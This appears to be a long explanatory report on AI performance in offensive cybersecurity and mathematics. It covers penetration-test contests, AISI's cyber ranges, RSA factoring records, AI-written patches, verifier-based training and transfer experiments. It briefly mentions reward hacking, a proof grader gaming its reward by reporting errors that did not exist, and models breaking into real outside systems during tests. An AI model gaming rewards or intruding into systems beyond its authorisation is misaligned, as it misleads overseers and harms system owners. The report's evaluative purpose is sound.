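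Each valid finding earned points for severity and technical complexity. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informative finding. The complexity score added points for how hard the flaw was to detect and how hard it was to exploit. Contestants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of earning them. For example, a critical flaw with 5 points each for detection and exploitation would earn 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 points if exploited, but 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 if only confirmed.

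| Contestant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

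The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. But it had nine valid findings, while the ten professionals together found 49 different flaws. As in the FrontierMath competition, people did much better when their results were pooled.

The study's headline figures on cost and rank come from different versions of the agent. The version with GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, far less than the roughly $60 an American penetration tester earns, but it finished seventh. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour, so it was barely cheaper than a human tester.

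ARTEMIS also made mistakes that people would not. It reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. With hints, ARTEMIS could find this flaw and three others it had missed, so it had more trouble noticing promising weaknesses than exploiting them.

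The study compared both sides over 10 hours, but a penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten professionals are also too few for firm statistical conclusions, and the best of ten volunteers may be well below the best in the world.

The models in ARTEMIS date from 2025, and newer ones are far better at long attacks. On CyScenarioBench, another benchmark from Irregular, which tests attacks with many stages, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 37% and GPT-6 Astra in 59%.

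AISI measures the same skill with "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. In its first range, The Last Ones, a full attack on a small company takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks were easy targets in some ways. AISI noted that they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that setting off alarms carried no penalty for a model.

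AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. The builders did not plant a route for attackers to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain control of the research systems.

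Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra would be unlikely to succeed in all 12 runs if its true success rate were below about 75%.

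The network still differed from a real one. It had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and had not installed the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, though forgotten systems would often make an attacker's job easier.

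AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. But the findings come from an undefended simulation. In a real company, a security team would have many hours to notice a typical attack and stop it.

Evading detection is the skill that has improved least. In Irregular's short, self-contained tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%.

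Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

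OpenAI has made the stronger claim that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's claim if a simulated network without defenders counts as a hardened target. Irregular's results, however, are evidence against the model being able to defeat the best-protected real systems.

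In 2026, several models broke into real outside systems during tests, without step-by-step human direction. Some of those systems may have been weakly defended, so the intrusions are little evidence of how AI would do against well-defended ones.

AI can therefore carry out an entire attack at a professional level, and probably faster than most professionals. There is no human team's time on Zero Energy to compare with. Testing AI against the best specialists would require both to attack the same unfamiliar network while an alert security team defends it.

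### Speed, persistence and new ideas

An AI can beat people at a security task without having better ideas. Records for breaking RSA encryption illustrate the difference between better results and better ideas. An RSA key contains a very large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the key. The RSA challenge numbers are a public set of such products, which researchers use to measure how large a number can be factored.

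PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that the record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude.

The standard method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. The work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly in proportion to:

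exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. They did not reduce the amount of work with a better method. The engineering was difficult, and AI let one person do it very quickly, but a team of human specialists with the same chips and enough time could presumably have done it too.

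The practical threat is the same whether or not the idea was new. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. By the same formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record.

Persistence and text-based tools also helped ARTEMIS, though neither required a new kind of attack. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS assigned another agent to investigate, and at one point it had eight working at once. One of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. The professionals also gave up on an old server when their modern browsers couldn't load its page, but ARTEMIS connected with a text-based tool and broke in.

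The Zero Energy runs provide better evidence of original thinking. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and called it original research. Specialists do the same with unfamiliar systems, so the behaviour makes the models comparable to skilled researchers, but not necessarily better. A stronger sign of superhuman ability would be a new class of vulnerability that the best specialists had overlooked, and Mozilla did not find one in Mythos Preview's work.

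### Repairing flaws

A repair has to stop the attack and keep the program working, and the second is harder to check. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 letters. A patch that rejects every name longer than 10 letters would stop the crash and pass a test that repeats the attack, but many people could no longer enter their names.

AI did fairly well in a contest that tested repairs automatically. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven AI systems examined 54 million lines of real open-source code in which DARPA had planted 63 flaws. Shapira recounts that the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA reported that patches in the final took an average of 45 minutes.

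Patching appeared to be the easiest skill on BountyBench, a benchmark of real security flaws. The best results were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for patching them. The patching task starts with a flaw that is known to exist, while the finding task requires a search for one.

AI systems did much worse in a stricter test by the password-manager company 1Password. It examined security patches by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, both newer than the systems in DARPA's contest, and found only about a quarter acceptable. The others failed to fix the flaw properly or changed how the program worked, and about 5% introduced new vulnerabilities.

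The three results come from different flaws and different standards, so they do not show that AI became worse at repairs. But the gap suggests that a careful maintainer might reject a patch that passes automatic tests. People also write bad patches, so a fair comparison would have maintainers grade patches from AI and from experienced developers without knowing who wrote them. Until someone does that with the newest models, there is no good case that AI repairs software better than the best people, and there is some evidence that it is considerably worse.

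This weakness matters more as AI finds more flaws. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. AI can write a patch in that time, but someone who understands the program still has to check it.

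## Why did mathematics and hacking advance first?

In mathematics and hacking, unlike in most professional work, a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can therefore let a model practise on millions of tasks without paying people to grade each attempt. Users can also run the model many times and keep only the attempt that worked. This is the most common explanation for why AI advanced first in these fields, but there are several others, such as AI companies' special interest in mathematics.

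### How models practise

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, which mostly teaches it to imitate what people have written. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it then learns from its own attempts:

1. Developers set a task with a result that a program can check, such as a theorem to prove.
2. The model makes many attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
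3. A verifier marks each attempt as right or wrong.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
5. As the model improves, the developers give it harder tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that this became a standard stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into smaller calculations.

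Task difficulty matters because one common method compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and five attempts pass, for an average score of 0.05. Each success is 0.95 above the average, and each failure is 0.05 below it. If all 100 attempts pass or all fail, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a version of the loop that addresses this by generating new problems of suitable difficulty.

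Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a well-documented example. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that people had written far too few problems in Lean to train it, so they used a language model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement and Lean could check the attempt. AlphaProof lost one point for each step in a proof, which favoured short proofs. The main training used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

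For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those first. This raised its success rate on two sets of contest problems by about 15 percentage points, compared with a long search without the extra training. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

### What checks a proof or an exploit

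The simplest verifier in mathematics is an answer key. It works for problems with a numerical answer, but a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems whose solutions a program can check directly from practice problems whose solutions it can check only against a known answer. Open problems have no answer key, so practice with answer keys helps with them only if the skill carries over. The proof checker Lean doesn't need an answer key, so it can check new proofs.

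Lean can check a proof that people don't fully understand. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof puts the equations behind much of particle physics on a firm mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean statement with the original problem and were satisfied. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

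In security, developers can hide a secret in a copy of the target, as in a capture-the-flag contest, and reward the model for retrieving it. They can then restore the copy and let the model try again. This makes hacking well suited to the same kind of training, but the argument relies on that suitability rather than on a published training run like AlphaProof's.

Defence is harder to check than attack. One working exploit proves that a program is insecure, but many failed attacks don't prove that it is secure. A commenter on the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argued that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to examine the whole program because an attacker could have hidden a weakness anywhere in it.

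Several companies are trying to remove this obstacle by proving in Lean that software behaves as intended. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify exactly how the software should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything users will do. AI is better at building exploits than at repairing flaws, as one would expect if verifiers matter.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

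A verifier also makes an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, and its tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 200 tries is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

On average, four of the 200 attempts are right, and 98% of the time at least one is. A perfect verifier finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. Without a verifier, a user who picks at random still has only a 2% chance of getting a correct answer.

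Choosing the most common answer can help, but only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A mistake that appears in ten of the 200 attempts would be chosen over a correct answer that appears in four. This method is also of little use for long proofs, since two attempts will rarely be identical.

An imperfect verifier helps less than one might expect, because a model that is usually wrong gives it many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. The share of accepted answers that are right depends heavily on how many wrong ones it also accepts:

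| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| None | 100% |

The least reliable verifier in the table accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. A model trained with it would get most of its rewards for wrong answers and could learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, a problem known as reward hacking.

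The 98% figure depends on the tries being independent, each with a 2% chance of success. But a model may lack an idea that a problem requires and fail every time. Suppose it solves 4% of the problems in a set on half its tries and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 200 attempts at each problem would solve only about 4% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on Erdős's conjectures look more like this, since it solved two conjectures on every try and never solved most of the others.

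Cost is another limit. At up to $300 per attempt, as in that test, 200 attempts at a single conjecture could cost $60,000.

### Some answers are easier to check than others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much checking helps on different tasks. They had 37 language models answer questions from nine benchmarks and judge whether answers were right. They defined the "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the first row of the table above, the gain would be 16% − 2%, or 14 percentage points.

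The gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about science, social science or common sense. Solving a Sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that lacks that knowledge will often miss a mistake.

The models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so they gained more from checking unrelated models' work than from checking their own.

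The verifiers in this study were language models, not exact programs like Lean, and they chose among finished answers instead of providing rewards for training. The results support the claim that checking helps some tasks more than others, but they don't show how much faster models improve at those tasks during training.

### Hilton's argument about mathematics

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* after AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. He argued that AI might become vastly superhuman at mathematics while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. He defined "vastly superhuman" as being able to prove or disprove within hours a statement that a human mathematician could settle in about ten years.

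His argument starts from games. Once researchers had cheap, automatic feedback, they needed relatively little work to build superhuman programs for board games and video games. Mathematics offers similar feedback, but it lacks a ready supply of suitable problems. Problems with solutions written by people are not enough to train a model that is better than people. Hilton thought two further ingredients, together with enough computing, would probably suffice:

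- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems must cover the mathematics that people care about and increase in difficulty by small steps.
- **Reliable translation into formal language.** Mathematicians state interesting problems in ordinary language, but a formal proof is much harder to fake than a persuasive essay.

AlphaProof had early versions of both. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 several AI systems could translate research-level proofs into Lean. Two had translated solutions to open Erdős problems, and another project had formalised a result in mathematical physics in ten days, guided by one mathematician. The Lean proofs from the autumn were far larger, so translation is no longer a serious obstacle. But this doesn't show how much the companies use formal proofs as rewards in training.

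One commenter doubted that formal translation was necessary, arguing that people became good at mathematics mostly by checking informal proofs, so an AI that checked them reliably enough might be sufficient. Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not driven the 2025 Olympiad results, but said that training still seemed to depend on known answers, which run out beyond the human level, and that machine learning systems are easier to fool than people. He said he was not confident of this.

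Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the commenter's view in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, using scores from mathematicians as examples. It gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real.

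They then used the grader's scores to reward a model for writing proofs. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade, which gave the researchers new examples for training the grader. In the last two rounds, the models labelled all the new proofs without human help. Mathematicians checked the final system's proofs for the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The system scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

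The method still needed human grades to start, and the hardest Olympiad problems remained difficult for it. Contest problems are much shorter than research problems. OpenAI's October release shows that informal proofs can be correct at research level too, but checking misses some errors. Besides the three manuscripts it withdrew, OpenAI re-reviewed 14 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI's Mathematical Breakthrough*.

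The disagreement matters outside mathematics because exact verifiers like Lean can't assess work such as a business plan. If exact verifiers are essential, fields without them should fall well behind, but if a trained grader is nearly as good, developers could build similar graders for other work. The commenter expected such graders to help with software engineering and other tasks that are fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that easily checked software would stay close to mathematics, but thought most work in the economy was harder to check.

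### Wei's and Karpathy's broader claims

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, extended the idea to all tasks in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Training is easiest, he argued, if:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality
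- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

His example of a task that fails these conditions is inventing a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is healthy for most people would take years. Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program.

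Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and most of them are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. As Wei himself says, a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular.

Easy checking is not enough by itself, because the model must also sometimes succeed or come measurably close. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives encryption as an example where checking a solution takes a split second but finding one is practically impossible. A wrong guess at the factors of an RSA number usually gives no hint about the right ones, so a model that only guessed would have no successes to learn from.

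Packing shapes is much easier to learn by trial and error. Wei's example is the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Every valid arrangement has an outer hexagon of measurable size, so a program can improve the arrangement gradually. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by repeatedly proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* makes a similar claim by comparing AI with earlier computers. In the 1980s, the easiest jobs to automate were those a programmer could specify as exact steps, such as bookkeeping. Karpathy argues that AI most easily automates tasks it can practise, which means developers must be able to restart the task, run many attempts efficiently and reward each one automatically. He expected slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

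In 2026 Karpathy contrasted models that could reorganise a large program or find security flaws on their own with a free voice assistant that still failed at simple questions. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects this contrast to his earlier essay and names writing and consulting as fields without a clear score to improve. However, Karpathy was comparing the best paid products with an older free one, so part of the difference comes from the models rather than the tasks.

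### Other explanations for the early lead

**Company priorities.** AI companies have worked on mathematics for years. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers celebrated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic problems, compared with 60% for children aged 9 to 12. Hilton thought the companies chose mathematics mainly because it was tractable, brought publicity and led to discoveries useful for other AI research.

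Karpathy has also stressed the companies' choices about what to train. Dubach recounts Karpathy's example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Dubach takes this as evidence that ability follows what the companies put into training. Chess was just as easy to check before the improvement, so checkability lets a company train a skill but doesn't ensure that it will. Checkability and company choices are hard to separate as explanations, because companies chose mathematics partly for its checkability.

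Models learn from text, and people have published a great deal of mathematics and code. AlphaProof began with about 300 billion tokens of both. But it had only about 300,000 examples of steps from human-written Lean proofs, and it practiced mostly on problems that another model had translated. Its success rate on new problems then rose steadily during reinforcement learning, with no new human proofs. Written data gave AlphaProof a starting point, but practice with a verifier improved it much further. Law and history also have enormous written records, so data alone would not give mathematics a special advantage.

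A model can write a proof or attack a computer without a body or a laboratory. Wei thinks AI has improved faster in the digital world than in the physical one because repetition is faster there. This can explain why AI advanced in theorem proving before plumbing, but not why it would do so before consulting or copywriting, which people also do largely on computers.

**Failed attempts are often harmless.** A mathematician can throw away 199 bad proofs and publish the good one. A commenter on Hilton's essay listed harmless retries among the factors that matter most, and noted that much of mathematics allows them but very few real-world uses do. Failed attacks are harmless on a test network, but on a real one they can alert the defenders. This explanation overlaps with the verifier explanation, since Karpathy's conditions include being able to restart a task and try it many times. The two differ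 for a task such as writing a short story, where a bad draft does no harm but no program can reliably pick out the best draft.

**Missing information.** A theorem's statement contains everything needed to decide whether a proof is right. A request for a marketing plan leaves out much of what a good plan depends on, such as the client's history and tastes. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this as a ceiling on reliability:

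R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the desired output Y, and I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request X removes. If the request settles the output completely, R* is 1. More context can raise the ceiling R* for a medical diagnosis, but it can never raise it to 1 for creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good.

Majumdar found that on mathematics benchmarks where the best models' scores had levelled off, the scores were almost perfect, while on most writing benchmarks they had levelled off well below the maximum. A human writer given the same short request would also face a ceiling, so this difference explains why AI would do worse than people only if people know things about the job that nobody has told the AI.

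### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different pattern of progress:

| Main cause | AI should advance fastest at | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | Tasks a program can check, even within one field | Equally fast progress on tasks in the field that no program can check |
| Company priorities | Whatever companies spend most on training | Slow progress on a task despite heavy spending |
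| Written data | Fields with the most published text | Fast progress where there are few human examples |
| Digital work | Anything people do entirely on a computer | Slow progress on some computer-based work |
| Cheap failure | Work that anyone can retry without harm | Slow progress on harmless work that is hard to check |
| Missing information | Tasks with complete instructions | Slow progress even after the AI receives all the context |

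Comparisons within a field are especially useful because they hold many of these factors constant. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper contained a correct proof, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said the paper was "not written for humans". The same company produced the proof and its explanation, both were in the same subject, and a bad draft of either does no harm. However, Lean could check only the proof. Exploits and repairs differ in a similar way. Both comparisons support the view that verifiers are the main cause, though OpenAI may simply have put more effort into finding the proof than into explaining it.

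AlphaProof's improvement during training is stronger evidence because it compares the same system before and after practice with a verifier. It shows that such practice works for theorem proving, but not that practice with human graders would have worked less well in other fields. A company could test that by training two copies of the same model with equal budgets, one on proofs checked by Lean and the other on business advice graded by experts. If both improved by similar amounts relative to the best people in each field, company priorities would explain more of the early lead in mathematics than verifiers would.

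## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to other work?

AI has become much better at proofs and exploits by practicing with a verifier. Researchers disagree about whether this practice also helps with work that no verifier can grade. Ability may be largely a single general factor, as psychologists believe it is in people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In that case, a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should soon be good at law, strategy and tax advice. But ability may instead be a large collection of separate skills, in which case success in mathematics predicts little about other work.

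The evidence comes from training experiments and benchmark scores. Only the experiments can demonstrate transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another, because scores can show only that the same models tend to be good at both.

### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

Developers usually train models on mathematics with a verifier, and on conversation with a reward model, a second AI system that has learned from people's preferences and scores a whole answer without knowing the correct one. If the two kinds of training have different effects, either the questions or the reward could be responsible. The most informative experiment, in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), varied the questions and the reward separately.

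Each training run started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 4 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The run used 5,000 prompts from one of three sources: competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended requests to a chatbot. The training method was otherwise almost identical across runs, and each took about three hours on eight graphics chips.

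The researchers then tested each model on mathematics, short programming tasks and conversation. In the two conversation tests, an AI judge compared each model's answers with another model's, and the score was the tested model's win rate.

| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
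| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Scores in mathematics and code barely depended on the type of training. The model trained only on mathematics gained 24 points in code, although its prompts included almost no programming. The model trained only on conversation did about as well in mathematics as the mathematics-trained model. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to prefer correct and well-reasoned answers.

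Conversation depended much more on the training. Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard, so skill at checkable problems carried over to conversation only in part. More checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests.

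Developers can train one model for both mathematics and chat. When half the training prompts were mathematics and half were chat, with the reward model scoring both, the model kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and had a 54.0% win rate on AlpacaEval.

Some of this apparent transfer may reflect existing ability rather than new learning. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the code score from 58.5% to 83.5%, and larger sets raised it no higher. A set that small can't teach much programming, so the model probably already knew how to write these programs and the training made it use that knowledge. In mathematics, the model's reasoning improved, not just its formatting. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer had been rare from the start.

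This limits what we can predict from the experiment about the strongest models. A few hours of training on mathematics can bring out abilities that a model had already learned from text. Once the model is using those abilities, the much longer training that leads to new proofs might not keep improving its conversation at the same rate.

The results were similar with a model twice the size. After training on mathematics with a verifier, its win rate on AlpacaEval was 35.6%, compared with 63.6% after chat training. Chat training also led to higher scores when a different AI system judged the answers, but the gap was smaller. The smaller model scored 8.9% after mathematics training and 21.9% after chat training.

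The conversation tests may favour chat training, because the judge and the reward model both score answers by how much people would probably like them. The chat-trained model writes longer answers, but it still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0% to 62.8%, after the scores were adjusted for length and formatting. A bigger limitation is that the tests involve single short answers, and a good chat reply is very different from a business strategy that works over several years.

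### Imitation can do harm

In an earlier study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics. Most had not improved much at other tasks, and some had become worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally did better on other tasks than those trained to imitate written solutions.

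The researchers then compared the two methods by training two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions. The other made its own attempts and received a reward for correct answers.

| Type of test (average of four) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
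| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other language tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Imitation greatly improved mathematics but more than halved the score on other language tasks. Reinforcement learning improved all three. Huan and colleagues argue that this is because imitation pulls a model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own answers and so changes it less. The words that the model favoured more after reinforcement learning were often logical ones, such as "But" and "So", while those it favoured more after imitation included many that were irrelevant to the task.

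Yin and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained their small model to imitate mathematics solutions. Its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 43.4% to 10.1%.

The benefits of reinforcement learning were less even than the averages suggest. To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues divided a model's average relative improvement on other tasks by its average relative improvement in mathematics:

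transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means that the other tasks improved as much as mathematics, in relative terms. The index was about 80 for other reasoning tasks and 29 for other language tasks. But relative gains are very large when the starting score is low. On one planning test, the score rose sixfold, from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the index for other reasoning tasks falls to 15. On a test of questions asked during a conversation, the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the index for other language tasks falls to 5.

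A very low starting score may mean that the untrained model failed to answer in the expected form, in which case a large rise would be weak evidence of better reasoning. On tests where the model started higher, the gains were often small. Its score on medical exam questions rose from 37.6% to 40.2%, and on following instructions from 69.2% to 70.0%. Its science and code scores rose more, by 15 and 11 points. In this experiment, practice at mathematics helped most with other kinds of reasoning and did little for medical knowledge or following instructions.

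### Rewarding reasoning without a verifier

Whether skill at mathematics carries over would matter less if developers could directly reward good reasoning on work that can't be checked. One idea, which needs no verifier, is to collect good answers and reward the model for any reasoning that makes it more likely to produce them.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested several versions of it. The simplest uses the probability that the model would write the example answer word for word, but this fails for long answers. Suppose an answer has 200 words and the model gives each one a 90% chance. The probability of the whole answer is:

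0.9^200 ≈ 0.0000000007

If better reasoning raises each word's chance to 91%, the probability is still only 0.000000006, so the reward is close to zero either way. The logarithm of the probability is more useful because it rises from about −21 to −19.

Training with the logarithm as the reward worked at least as well as training with ordinary rewards on mathematics problems with short answers. On long answers that no program could check, it did only about as well as imitation. The models also almost stopped writing out their reasoning before answering. They learned to produce the answers but gained nothing from reasoning first, which had helped so much in mathematics.

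These models were small, and an example answer is a poor standard for much professional work. Two excellent legal memos on the same question may share few sentences, so a model could reason well and still give the example a low probability. The result is evidence against one way of extending the training. A reward model avoids this problem because it can score an answer that nobody has written before.

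### A common scale for different fields

The other evidence comes from the scores of released models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's benchmark results into a single number, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a broad ability useful for many tasks. A single number can predict scores well only if models that are good at some benchmarks tend to be good at others.

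Scores for separate fields show where a model's overall score is misleading. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates them using only benchmarks from one field, while keeping the difficulty of each benchmark fixed. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and 170 in mathematics. It therefore did as well on mathematics as expected of a model with an overall score of 170, but worse than such a model would on other benchmarks. Its software engineering score was 164.

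Claude models have tended to show the opposite profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations scored higher in software engineering than overall, and lower in mathematics. By May, the mathematics gap had shrunk to one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The software advantage has varied since then. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 both overall and in software engineering, and Claude Opus 5 scored 159 overall and 161 in software engineering, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering.

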